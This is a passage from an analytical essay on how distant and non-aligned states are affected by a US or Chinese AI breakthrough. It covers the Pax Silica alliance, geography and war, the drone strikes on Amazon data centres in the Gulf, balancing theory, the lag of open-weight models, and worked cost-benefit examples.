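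Critics of the EU's decision to join Pax Silica see it as bandwagoning with the United States. infoLibre's *La Unión Europea se une a la Pax Silica*, an article from the French outlet Mediapart, calls the decision a form of advanced vassalage and compares the name to Pax Romana, the peace that Rome imposed on its empire. The timing gives this reading some support. The EU, Germany and Greece joined on 23 June, according to ABC Color's *La alianza de EE.UU. para suministros de IA frente a China crece* (2026). That was eleven days after Washington cut off foreign access to Anthropic's newest models and a week before it lifted the restrictions. Officials had presumably prepared the decision before the cut-off, but they still went ahead after it.

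The EU's own explanation for joining is closer to insurance than to submission. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) argues that membership will contribute to Europe's technological sovereignty, and links it to the EU's new plans for domestic chip production. A state that had submitted to the United States would have less reason to fund an alternative. The EU was also slower to accept the November text. *Pax Silica USA e “dichiarazione di San Francisco”*, an article on the Italian technology news site Key4biz, reports that Brussels had reservations about the text's vague definitions, its reference to superintelligence and its effect on the EU's freedom to regulate. The EU was still expected to sign within days, along with Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands.

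Membership has not yet proved to be very useful insurance. The June cut-off applied to citizens of every foreign member, including the founders. When The National asked about it during the summit that month, a State Department representative said that American technological dominance and the protection of critical technologies "are not mutually exclusive". Key4biz also notes that the San Francisco Declaration is not binding, provides no money and gives no member a share of chip production or computing power. A government might still join to avoid being left out of whatever the group does next. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that some observers of India's accession see Pax Silica as a club whose members could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain.

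Governments probably joined for different reasons. Insurance best explains the EU's behaviour, and balancing explains much of Japan's. The UAE is closer to Schweller's idea of bandwagoning for profit, since it bargained for access and investment rather than surrendering to a threat. But signing required so little that the signatures can't show why each government joined. Patell and Guest's argument about signals implies that a state that would never sacrifice anything to oppose China could sign as easily as one that would.

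On the day of the San Francisco signing, according to Tseng, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries. A host country that enforces the rule will lose Chinese customers and may anger Beijing. If the UAE or Singapore accepts those losses without American pressure, that will be much better evidence of balancing than its signature.

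## The view that geography still matters

A country that allies with the leader in AI still has the same neighbours. The UAE negotiated its way into the American AI network, but Iran is still across the Gulf, and in March 2026 Iranian drones hit two American-owned data centres on Emirati soil. People who think geography still matters accept that distance does not stop software from spreading. They argue that a lead in AI harms nobody until a government turns it into military force, coercion or help for a client, and that governments mostly use these against their neighbours. A breakthrough in a distant country would then threaten most countries through a local rival that it had armed or emboldened.

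War clusters among neighbours. In *Dangerous Dyads* (1992), the political scientist Stuart Bremer used about 200,000 yearly observations of pairs of states from 1816 to 1965 to find out which pairs were most likely to start a war. Being neighbours, by land or across a narrow stretch of water, mattered more than anything else he tested, including whether the two were allies or democracies. His finding is a weaker guide to coercion, which may need no army, and to great powers, which have often fought far from home.

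### The leader's own region

If China achieved the breakthrough, it would have the most use for it nearby. It claims Taiwan, which is about 130 kilometres from its coast at the nearest point. It also disputes the Senkaku Islands with Japan, and several reefs and shoals with the Philippines. Unlike Chile, these three are already China's rivals in territorial disputes, so stronger Chinese forces would threaten them just by improving China's chances of prevailing.

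Supplies are another reason to expect a leader to fight close to home. Weisiger expects lost drones to need constant replacement, which would be much easier over a short distance. A cargo ship travelling at 20 knots crosses the Taiwan Strait in under four hours, so it could make a return trip every day. The voyage from China to Chile, roughly 18,500 kilometres, takes three weeks each way. To deliver the same number of drones per day, China would need about 42 times as many ships. AI might make the drones much cheaper and better, but it would hardly shorten the voyage.

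Small territories are also harder to defend. Weisiger notes that modern armies survive heavy firepower partly by giving up ground to gain time. Ukraine has been able to do this, but Taiwan is less than 150 kilometres across and has little ground to give, and the Philippine marines who live on a rusting ship at Second Thomas Shoal have none. But Weisiger also expects advanced AI to make well-supplied defensive positions even harder to attack, so an American breakthrough could make Taiwan much safer if Washington shared it and supplies kept arriving. Taiwan imports more than nine-tenths of its energy, so China might gain more from an AI lead of its own by blockading the island than by trying to land on it.

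The United States fits this argument less well, because it has long used force far beyond the Americas. It went to war with Iran in February 2026, and *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) describes this as the first conflict in which the American military used frontier AI on such a scale. A rival's lead in AI was dangerous for Iran even though Tehran is about 10,000 kilometres from Washington.

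Geography still mattered in the war. The United States had bases and warships around the Gulf and fought alongside Israel, so the relevant distance was from Iran to the nearest American forces. By that measure, the United States is close to many countries. China has only one declared overseas military base, in Djibouti, so the claim that the state leading in AI will use its advantage first in its own region is much more convincing for a Chinese breakthrough than for an American one.

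### Weapons and intelligence for a local rival

A leader that cannot send an army to another continent can still send software, weapons or intelligence to a client there. Suppose a state has a strength of 50 at home. Its neighbour has a strength of 52 but loses 3 in crossing the border, so it arrives with 49, too little to win. If a distant leader's AI makes the neighbour's forces a tenth stronger, they start with about 57, arrive with about 54 and can win. The leader's own forces do not travel, so Boulding's gradient weakens only the neighbour's forces, which travel a short distance.

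Foreign technology has affected regional wars in this way before. In 2020 Azerbaijan fought Armenia for 44 days over Nagorno-Karabakh and recovered much of the territory it had lost in the 1990s. It relied heavily on Turkish drones and on Israeli loitering munitions, which circle above a battlefield until they find a target and then crash into it. Turkey was a hostile neighbour of Armenia. Israel was neither Armenia's rival nor its patron, but its technical lead still harmed Armenia because Azerbaijan could buy Israeli weapons.

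The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 is a closer parallel, because it may have involved intelligence as well as weapons. Pakistan flew Chinese J-10C fighters. Two months later a senior Indian general, Rahul Singh, said China had given Pakistan live information about Indian deployments during the conflict. Pakistan's army chief denied that Pakistan had received outside support. If Singh was right, a Chinese breakthrough would threaten India from two directions, across the Himalayas and through Pakistan. AI that could turn satellite images into a list of targets within minutes would make such help far more valuable. Pakistan has a similar reason to worry about an American breakthrough, since India has joined Washington's AI alliance and might receive some of its benefits.

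However, clients do not fully control what they receive. Gupta recalls that in 2022, Ukrainian sea drones heading for Russian ships in Crimea lost their connection and washed ashore because Elon Musk had decided not to activate his company's Starlink satellite service there. During the war with Iran, the imaging company Planet Labs withheld pictures of the conflict zone at the White House's request. India bought Rafale fighters from France without the source code for their radar and mission computer, so it needs French permission to fit its own weapons to them.

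A supplier could also weaken an AI system without openly withdrawing it. Gupta warns of a "soft kill switch", in which the supplier's government slows the system's responses or quietly substitutes an older model. A delay of 200 milliseconds could ruin a strike, and the client might never learn whether the delay was deliberate.

Instead of arming itself, the threatened state can therefore try to persuade the leader to restrain its client. Armenia could have asked Israel to stop selling to Azerbaijan, but it had little to offer in return. A larger country such as India has more to bargain with. A supplier cannot recall open-weight models, and both sides can run them, so they would give the client less of an advantage and the leader less influence over how the client used them.

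### The drone strikes on Amazon's data centres

AI infrastructure can also make the country that hosts it a target. On 28 February 2026, American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes* (2026) reports that Iran retaliated by firing drones and missiles at the Gulf states. Before dawn on 1 March, according to Asia Times, Iranian Shahed drones struck two data centres in the UAE run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business.

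A third AWS site, in Bahrain, was also damaged. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain signal a new kind of war*, counts all three as struck. According to Amazon, as reported in Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026), drones "directly struck" the two Emirati sites, while a strike near the Bahraini one damaged its infrastructure. It is unclear whether Iran was aiming at the Bahraini site.

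AWS divides each of its regions into availability zones, separate groups of data centres with their own power, so that customers can keep working if one zone fails. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reports that the attack shut down two of the UAE's three zones. It caused structural damage, interrupted power and disrupted computing, storage and database services. The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services* reports that about 60 AWS services were affected, and Kahn mentions outages in banking and payments. Amazon warned that recovery would take a long time because the damage was physical.

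The trouble continued for weeks, and on 24 March AWS said that drone attacks had disrupted its service in Bahrain, according to Arab News' *Amazon's cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026). The company did not give the exact location or the extent of any damage, but it was helping customers move to its servers elsewhere in the world.

Multiple zones protect customers well against accidents but much less well against an enemy. If each of three zones independently had a one in a thousand chance of failing on any given day, two or more would fail on the same day about once every 900 years. Iran could disable two in one day because it chose its targets together. According to Tom's Hardware, the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, called the attack the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud providers.

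In this case the AI leader was the United States, the patron of both host countries, and the attacker was its enemy, Iran. Iran could not easily reach a data centre in Virginia, but it could reach American-owned ones across the Gulf. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) links the damage to the rapid growth of data centres in the region. A state that gains better AI by hosting its patron's machines may therefore be drawn into some of its patron's wars, especially if it is within range of the patron's enemies. New Zealand could host the same machines at much less risk because it is far from Iran.

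The strikes are weaker evidence that data centres draw countries into wars they would otherwise have avoided. Iran was attacking many kinds of target in the Gulf, reportedly including the port of Jebel Ali in Dubai, and Bahrain hosts the headquarters of the US Fifth Fleet. The UAE and Bahrain would probably have come under fire without any AWS sites. But according to Asia Times, Iran has since indicated that it regards commercial data centres as targets. The damaged sites also served customers from countries with different geopolitical alignments, as Gupta points out, so some businesses lost service because of a war that did not involve their governments.

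Cables and chip plants create similar dangers. In February 2023 the two undersea cables to Taiwan's Matsu Islands, close to the Chinese coast, broke within days of each other, leaving the islanders with very limited internet access for about seven weeks. Taiwanese officials blamed two Chinese vessels but did not show that the damage was deliberate. Taiwan's chip plants are more important to the AI race. Some people call them a "silicon shield" because China also needs the chips and would not want to destroy their source. *Broken Nest* (2021), by Jared McKinney and Peter Harris, proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy the plants itself if China invaded. The shield would be much weaker if the United States were close to a breakthrough that relied on Taiwanese chips. China would then have a strong reason to stop production, even if this did China great harm, so American success would put Taiwan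 in more danger.

### Alliances against land powers and sea powers

If nearness matters, states should form alliances against powerful neighbours more readily than against powerful countries overseas. Levy and Thompson (2010) tested this in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, using five centuries of alliances among great powers. They compared coalitions against the leading land power in Europe, such as Napoleonic France or Nazi Germany, with coalitions against the leading sea power in the world. The leading sea power, usually also the richest state, was the Netherlands in the seventeenth century and Britain in the eighteenth and nineteenth, and is the United States today.

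Great powers often combined against the leading land power but much less often against the leading sea power. As power in the global maritime system became more concentrated, opposing coalitions became fewer and smaller. Great powers also allied with the leading sea power more often than against it, and those alliances were larger. Levy and Thompson (2007), in *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing*, describe great powers balancing against leading land powers only when they approached dominance over Europe.

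Levy and Thompson attribute the difference to what armies can do. A large army can cross a border, occupy territory, take or destroy resources, remove a government and impose a new political system. A navy can do much less of this to another great power, and a trading state has less reason to try. They quote the writer Norman Angell, who asked in 1915 why the world feared German militarism but not British "marinism". He answered that British sea power did not interfere with other countries' social and political freedom. Great powers also wanted the leading sea power's help against a dominant land power or an old rival, just as Turkey wanted American help against the Soviet Union.

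An AI lead has features of both sea power and land power. It cannot by itself occupy a province, any more than a navy can, but like an army it might destroy resources, for example through cyberattacks on power stations, and it could conceivably help to bring down a government. If Levy and Thompson are right about why states oppose land powers more often than sea powers, distant states would tolerate a leading state that used AI to dominate markets, but might oppose one that used it to choose their rulers. China has fourteen land neighbours and unresolved territorial claims, so a Chinese breakthrough would be more likely than an American one to provoke an opposing coalition, even if the technology were identical.

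The findings are less comforting for weaker countries, because Levy and Thompson studied great powers and limit their claim about sovereignty to leading powers in more developed areas. The Dutch and British conquered much of Indonesia and India, but not France. A middle power without frontier AI may have more in common with the Indian states of 1750 than with France. Sea powers have also provoked great powers by interfering with trade. During the American War of Independence, France, Spain and the Netherlands fought Britain, and Russia organised a league of neutral states to resist British searches of their ships. An AI leader that repeatedly cut off foreign customers might provoke a similar reaction.

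### Why few states balanced against the United States after 1991

After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States had no equal. According to McCallion, it has accounted for around 40% of world military spending since the beginning of this century. Waltz and other balance-of-power theorists expected other states to form a coalition against it, but for many years none did.

Levy and Thompson do not find this puzzling, because the United States was a distant sea power. Walt gave a similar answer in a 2002 essay, *Keeping the World "Off-Balance"*. In his view, two oceans separated the United States from the other major powers, and it had shown no wish to conquer them. The political scientist John Ikenberry gave more weight to institutions in *After Victory* (2001), arguing that bodies such as NATO gave other countries a voice in US decisions and made American power less frightening.

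William Wohlforth, in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999), argued instead that the American lead was too large to challenge. He also made a different geographic argument. Russia, China, Japan and Germany were all in or beside Eurasia, so if any of them armed against the United States, it would alarm its own neighbours first, and those neighbours would be likely to balance against it rather than against Washington.

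Other scholars questioned whether states had failed to balance. In *Soft Balancing Against the United States* (2005), Robert Pape argued that they were resisting the United States diplomatically and economically, as when France, Germany and Russia opposed the invasion of Iraq in 2003 and Turkey refused to let American troops cross its territory. Stephen Brooks and Wohlforth replied that ordinary disagreements and domestic politics explained most of these cases. Waltz thought a balance would return eventually. McCallion also expects counterbalancing, and blames American commitments to distant allies for uniting the adversaries of the United States. He notes that the American share of the world economy, adjusted for price differences, fell from 20% to 15% after 2000, while China's rose from 8% to 19%.

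The explanations have very different implications for a state far from an AI leader.

| Why few states balanced after 1991 | What this implies for a distant state after an AI breakthrough |
|---|---|
| The United States was far away and did not seek to conquer other great powers | It has little to fear unless AI lets the leader control territory or governments from afar |
| Institutions restrained American power | Its safety depends on whether the leader keeps accepting such restraints |
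| The lead was too large, and possible rivals feared one another | It could be badly exposed and still not resist |
| States resisted by diplomatic and economic means | It might oppose the leader through votes, regulations and purchases rather than weapons |
| Balancing takes time | A fast breakthrough could succeed before a coalition formed |

The absence of a coalition therefore cannot show that distant states felt safe. Iran and North Korea, which resisted the United States most openly, are better evidence. Both had American forces close to their borders, which supports the geographic view if distance is measured from American bases. But President George W. Bush also named both as members of an "axis of evil" in 2002, so they had reason to fear American intentions wherever American troops were.

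### Nuclear weapons and the power to intervene

The political scientist Matthew Kroenig found that military reach helps to explain which states try to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. *Force or Friendship?* (2014) compares two explanations of great powers' policies from 1945 to 2000. The first is that great powers oppose nuclear weapons in enemies' hands and worry less about friends. The second is that they oppose nuclear weapons wherever they could otherwise use military force, because a nuclear-armed state is much harder to attack or threaten. Both explanations had some support, but the second performed significantly better. It helps to explain why the United States pressed two friendly governments, South Korea and Taiwan, to abandon their nuclear weapons programmes.

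Kroenig's finding suggests that states used to intervening in a rival's region have more to lose from that rival's AI breakthrough. The United States can send carriers to the western Pacific and would lose that freedom if Chinese AI could reliably find and sink them, whereas Brazil would lose nothing comparable. This may help explain why the most determined opposition to Chinese AI has come from across the Pacific. Washington restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, and then had to persuade Japan, which is much closer to China, to adopt similar controls. But the United States was also defending its own lead in AI, so military reach is probably not the whole explanation.

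In *Exporting the Bomb* (2010), his earlier book on why states help others acquire nuclear weapons, Kroenig found that states were more likely to provide sensitive technology to countries that shared an enemy with them, and less likely to provide it to countries over which they could project power. China's help for Pakistan, directed against India, fits both findings. If AI followed the same pattern, an AI leader with mainly regional military reach, such as China, would share its best systems with distant clients more readily than the United States would.

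A country that has been given the means to build a nuclear weapon can use the weapon to deter its former supplier, but a country that supplies AI from its own servers can switch the system off. A country that leads in AI therefore has less reason to withhold it from a client than a nuclear supplier does, and the client's local rival has more reason to worry.

### Where states aim their cyberattacks

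Governments have been able to attack computers on other continents for decades, and distance makes such attacks little harder. Yet in *The Dynamics of Cyber Conflict Between Rival Antagonists* (2014), Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness found that most cyber disputes between rival states were regional. They studied 126 pairs of rivals from 2001 to 2011 and found cyber incidents between only 20 pairs, or 16%. If reach alone decided who was threatened, the targets should have been scattered around the world.

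The study's design partly favours this result, because most rivals are neighbours and it left out states that were not rivals. Valeriano, Maness and colleagues have since extended their data to 2020, but kept the focus on rivals. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, lists publicly known state-sponsored cyber operations since 2005, whether or not the states involved are rivals. It attributes about three-quarters of them to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Many of their targets have been in the United States, which is far from all four capitals. Much of this activity is espionage, which governments conduct against both friends and enemies.

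Sabotage seems to follow political disputes more closely. Russian hackers cut off power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015, and hackers linked to Iran wiped some 30,000 computers at Saudi Arabia's state oil company in 2012. Those targets were nearby, but states have also sabotaged distant countries with which they had a specific quarrel. The United States and Israel damaged Iranian centrifuges with the Stuxnet program, and in 2022 Iran attacked government systems in Albania, which was sheltering an Iranian opposition group.

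A regional attack can also harm distant countries by accident. Russia aimed the NotPetya malware at Ukraine in 2017, but it spread to companies around the world, including the Danish shipping firm Maersk. The White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion. Attackers may also choose a distant target for a regional purpose. In 2023 Microsoft reported that Chinese hackers had entered American infrastructure, including systems on the Pacific island of Guam. The company judged with moderate confidence that they were preparing to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis.

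Past attacks may be a poor guide to what governments would do with much better AI. Suppose sabotaging a neighbour's power grid is worth 100 to an attacker and sabotaging a distant country's is worth 5. If each operation costs 20, mostly in skilled people's time, only the neighbour is worth attacking. If AI cuts the cost to 2, both are worth attacking. The neighbour is still the more valuable target, but the distant country is no longer safe just because it matters less to the attacker. Models that can complete an intrusion with little human help, as Mythos Preview did in a simulation, make such a fall in cost more plausible.

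### Whether cheap reach removes the old protection

The same problem affects much of the historical evidence. Earlier sea powers may have seemed harmless to inland states because the sea powers could not easily reach them, but an AI leader might be able to. Britain's war with China from 1839 to 1842 shows how quickly this protection can disappear. British sailing ships could raid the coast but had difficulty moving up rivers. Steamships such as the *Nemesis*, with an iron hull and a shallow draught, could tow warships inland against the current. In 1842 a British fleet went up the Yangtze and blocked the Grand Canal, which carried grain to Beijing, and China soon accepted British terms.

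Drones have also made some distant targets easier to reach. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine damaged bombers at an air base in Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometres from its territory, with small drones that it had smuggled into Russia on lorries. The drones were cheap, but President Volodymyr Zelensky said the operation had taken more than eighteen months to prepare. AI might do much of the planning for such an attack and guide the drones to their targets, but someone would still have to get the lorries across the border.

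Even a leader that could easily reach every country would need a reason to coerce a particular one. Britain fought China over trade and took Hong Kong and access to five ports, but did not try to govern the whole country. Most states have more disputes with their neighbours than with distant countries, so their neighbours would probably remain the most likely to use AI against them. But a breakthrough could also create new disputes. A leader that wanted far more copper, lithium and electricity for its data centres might become much more interested in Chile or the Democratic Republic of Congo.

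## The view that distant and non-aligned states have little to fear or something to gain

A country that led in AI and wanted Chilean copper and lithium would probably buy them. Chile has no territorial dispute with the United States or China and sells minerals to both, so neither has much to gain by threatening it. On this view, a breakthrough by a country that is neither a rival nor a patron is mostly good for states like Chile. They would get better technology without paying to develop it, and some might benefit from a shift in power between Washington and Beijing.

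### Customers rather than targets

Walt counts hostile intentions among the sources of threat, and a state with no quarrel with the leader has little reason to expect them. Trade is also usually cheaper than coercion. A leader that seized a mine, for example, would have to guard and run it among people who resented the seizure. The leader's AI companies, having spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, would want as many foreign customers as possible.

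Argentina benefited greatly from Britain's industrial lead. British investors built its railways, British households bought its beef and grain, and by 1913 its income per head was among the highest in the world. The Royal Navy could have blockaded Buenos Aires at any time in those years, but Britain had no reason to. A trading partner that cannot pay its debts may still become a target, however. In December 1902, British, German and Italian warships blockaded Venezuela's ports because it had stopped paying its foreign debts.

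*In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (Leicht, 2025) describes an AI version of Argentina's position. In what Leicht calls a mercantilist world, the superpowers treat AI more like oil than a weapon and compete for revenue and market share. To buy chips and models, a middle power then needs only a good source of income, such as minerals, useful data or a place in the supply chain. Leicht thinks this could be the most stable of the arrangements he considers, and the one that spreads AI most evenly.

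### Who keeps the value of a new technology

Steam power and electricity were general-purpose technologies, meaning nearly every industry could use them. Many countries that grew rich from them had invented neither. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that American innovators kept only about 2% of the value of technological advances between 1948 and 2001. Nearly all the rest went to consumers, mostly through lower prices.

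Forethought gives two reasons why AI might follow this pattern. AI creates value only when combined with things such as factories, experienced workers, suppliers and trusted brands, most of which are outside the United States. Several AI companies may also sell similar products and undercut one another. Forethought presents this as the optimistic case and does not quantify it. Nordhaus's figure is for a whole economy in which competitors could usually copy an innovation eventually, but a state with a clear lead in AI might face much less competition.

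A simple example shows how much the buyer depends on the second-best supplier. Let v be what the leader's AI is worth to a state each year, and v2 and p2 the worth and price of the next-best AI. The leader can charge at most:

p2 + (v − v2)

At any higher price the state would do better with the runner-up. The figures in the table are invented.

| Situation | Worth of the leader's AI ($ billion a year) | Next-best AI | Highest price the leader can charge | What the state is sure to keep |
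|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before a breakthrough | 10 | Worth 7, costs 1 | 4 | 6 |
| After a breakthrough | 30 | Worth 7, costs 1 | 24 | 6 |
| After a breakthrough, with no other supplier | 30 | None | 30 | 0 |

The breakthrough in the second row triples the value of the leader's AI, but the leader can capture all of the increase. The state is no worse off because it can still buy from the runner-up. It would do much better if several companies in the leading country competed for its business, and worse if that country's government decided who could buy and on what terms.

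Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, argue that middle powers can compete and even lead in adapting frontier AI to their own governments and economies. According to a summary by the Foundation for American Innovation, the think tank that published the paper, these countries would have lost the race to build frontier models, so they are free to concentrate on using them, and they have working bureaucracies and industries to transform. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding offers some historical support in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), where he argues that in past industrial revolutions the countries that rose furthest were those that spread a general-purpose technology widely, even if others had led in inventing it.

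Poorer countries have less reason for confidence. The economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri found that over two centuries new technologies reached poor countries faster and faster, but the gap in how intensively rich and poor countries used them widened. Leicht and Ball's argument is compatible with this, since they treat the least developed countries as a separate case with too little to transform. Their advice also assumes that somebody will sell frontier AI to middle powers, though they list durable access to it among the questions these countries still have to answer.

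### Suppliers that bid for customers

Non-aligned states have profited from rivalry between suppliers before. In the 1950s India built three large steel plants with help from the Soviet Union at Bhilai, West Germany at Rourkela and Britain at Durgapur. Egypt had more trouble. In 1956 the United States withdrew its offer to help finance the Aswan High Dam, partly because Egypt had bought weapons from the Soviet bloc. The Soviet Union eventually provided financing instead, but by then Egypt had nationalised the Suez Canal, and Britain, France and Israel had invaded.

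The United States and China are competing to offer AI to other countries. On 23 July 2025 Donald Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of "full-stack" AI packages, which combine chips, data centres, models and applications, with federal help to finance them. Three days later, in Shanghai, the Chinese premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and offered to share Chinese experience and products, especially with developing countries. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, which draws on a June 2026 workshop, starts from the premise that the American lead gives Washington only a limited and probably shrinking time to shape how AI spreads. If this is right, Washington has good reason to offer generous terms soon.

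China's most attractive offer may be its open-weight models, because a foreign government cannot switch off a model that a customer has already downloaded. In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V4 models with open weights, at about a seventh of the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, according to ORF Middle East.

### How far open-weight models lag

The best open-weight models are somewhat worse than the best closed ones, which users can access only through the developer. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that open-weight models had been an average of four months behind closed ones since January. It measures this lag with an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 in April, about five months after Google released Gemini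 3 Pro, which scored 153.5.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured cyber skills separately in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It found that DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The table also includes findings from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and from an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as reported by ORF Middle East.

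| Source | What it measured | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 |
| CAISI, 2026 | General capability of DeepSeek V4 | About 8 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber skills | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs | About 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber skills | 6–7 |

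The shortest estimates of the gap may be too low. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. It concludes that the gap is almost twice what public benchmarks show, which would raise Epoch's estimate from four months to nearly the eight that CAISI estimates. The post also notes that private tests might overstate the gap, because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosts that may degrade them.

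A short lag can also leave a large difference in ability. AISI and CAISI jointly tested how well Kimi K3, a newer Moonshot model, could attack software. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the model beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models and could not complete the hardest exploits.

A model eight months behind the best is probably good enough for a tax office or a school system, but less adequate for a central bank whose attackers may have the newest model. The same lag would matter much more if automated research sped up AI progress.

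### Who uses Chinese models

By April 2026 Chinese models accounted for over 45% of weekly traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different AI models, according to ORF Middle East. Their share was under 2% in October 2024. This is evidence of rapid growth among developers who can easily switch models, but it does not measure China's share of the whole market, since many customers buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The figure also covers all Chinese models, not only those that customers can run themselves. Epoch lists one of the most popular, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, as available only through Alibaba's own service, so a customer that relied on it could be cut off.

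Evidence about particular regions is thinner. Microsoft, a competitor of DeepSeek, estimated in January 2026 that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people elsewhere. The estimate includes DeepSeek's chatbot as well as its open weights. In Uganda, Sunbird AI built its Sunflower models for local languages on Alibaba's Qwen. In Southeast Asia, the government-backed programme AI Singapore based a 2025 version of its Sea-Lion model on Qwen, after basing earlier versions on American models. Singapore helped to found the American-led group Pax Silica a few weeks later, so membership has not stopped its researchers from using Chinese technology. Latam-GPT, a Latin American project led from Chile, is based instead on Llama, the open-weight model of the American company Meta.

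The Gulf states are rich enough to deal with both sides on a much larger scale. Bilal Baloch, writing for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, reports that their sovereign wealth funds put more than $23 billion into AI and digital infrastructure in 2025. More than half came from one Abu Dhabi fund, Mubadala. Baloch compares the Gulf's dealings with American AI companies and Chinese hardware suppliers to the non-alignment of Jawaharlal Nehru, India's first prime minister. He is a partner in an Abu Dhabi venture capital firm, with an interest in the region's success, but he concedes that the Gulf must still buy its chips and frontier models from the United States and China.

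The Gulf may gain most in markets that the AI leaders have neglected. More than 400 million people speak Arabic as their first language, but Arabic makes up about 0.6% of the training data of leading language models. To help fill this gap, Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute trained its Falcon Arabic model on text originally written in Arabic.

### States that want a new order

Some governments might welcome a breakthrough because it upsets the balance of power. A state can join the stronger side for gain without feeling threatened. Schweller argues in *Bandwagoning for Profit* that Walt could hardly have found such states, because he studied only how states respond to threats.

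He describes a state's attitude to the existing order as x − y, where x is how much it would sacrifice to gain something new and y is how much it would sacrifice to keep what it has. Lions are strong, satisfied states for which y is much larger than x. Wolves, such as Nazi Germany, would risk everything to expand. Jackals also want more than they have, but they avoid risk and follow a stronger state to share its gains. Lambs will sacrifice little for either purpose, so they give in, go along with others or avoid conflicts.

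Jackals, the states that join a stronger power for gain, have sometimes done well. Bavaria and Baden gained territory by siding with Napoleon, and Hungary received parts of Czechoslovakia after it moved towards Hitler. Italy also sided with Hitler and suffered heavily when the coalition against Germany became stronger. Bavaria kept much of its gains because it changed sides in October 1813, just before Napoleon's defeat at Leipzig. If an AI leader had a decisive advantage, its followers would have no stronger coalition to join when it turned on them.

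A Chinese breakthrough would be most useful to governments that resent American power. Russia and Iran, which are under American sanctions, are obvious examples, but both are already close to China. Brazil and South Africa are less dissatisfied, though they have long wanted more influence in the United Nations and the International Monetary Fund. India wants this too but is unlikely to welcome a Chinese breakthrough, because China is its rival. An American breakthrough would offer these states less change to the present political order, because it would strengthen the country that has done most to uphold it.

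Schweller also describes states that join what they take to be the "wave of the future". He writes that Sputnik won the Soviet Union more followers than its military pressure did, and an impressive AI system might attract governments in the same way. But most of his cases concern states that gained land at another's expense. A ministry that downloads a Chinese model because it is cheap has not taken a side, and nobody has to lose for it to gain, so we can learn little about it from those cases.

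Lambs that do feel threatened can stay out of the contest, which Schweller calls distancing. They hope that the aggressor will exhaust itself, that its citizens will tire of the expense, or that stronger states will stop it before it reaches them. Geographic distance makes this easier. But an AI leader might grow stronger with each success, and so be hardest to resist by the time it turned to the states that had waited.

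### When opposition becomes worthwhile

A non-aligned government can weigh a likely gain from cheap AI against a small chance of domination. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its economy produces $500 billion a year and that the leader's AI adds $10 billion. If the government joins a coalition to prevent the breakthrough, it loses this AI and pays another $5 billion a year in lost trade and other costs. If the leader does come to dominate the state, this happens after five years and costs it $100 billion in every later year. Opposition is worthwhile only if the chance of domination is greater than:

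p* = (b + k)·T / (e·h·(T − 5))

Here b is the yearly gain from cheap AI, k is the yearly cost of opposition, h is the yearly harm from domination, T is the number of years the government looks ahead, and e is the share of the danger that its opposition would remove.

| Years the government looks ahead | Opposition removes all the danger | Opposition removes half | Opposition removes a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
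| 5 | Never worthwhile | Never worthwhile | Never worthwhile |
| 10 | 30% | 60% | Never worthwhile |
| 20 | 20% | 40% | Never worthwhile |
| 50 | 17% | 33% | Never worthwhile |

A government that looks only five years ahead never opposes the breakthrough, because it counts the costs of opposition but not the later harm. Looking 50 years ahead instead of ten nearly halves the threshold. In the last column, opposition costs $15 billion a year and prevents at most $10 billion a year of expected harm, so it would not be worthwhile even if domination were otherwise certain. Most non-aligned states acting alone are probably in this column, because they can do little to slow an American or Chinese AI company.

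A longer horizon has a much greater effect if opposition is needed only for the first five years, until it becomes clear whether the leader can dominate. The sacrifice then totals $75 billion, however far ahead the government looks. Over 50 years, the threshold is 1.7% instead of 17% if opposition removes all the danger, and 17% if it removes only a tenth. A small risk of permanent loss can therefore justify a temporary sacrifice. This version assumes that the state could buy cheap AI again after five years, which is doubtful if it had helped to stop the people who made it. Both versions also give a loss in 40 years the same weight as one today, which few finance ministries would accept.

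### Whether suppliers would go on selling and publishing

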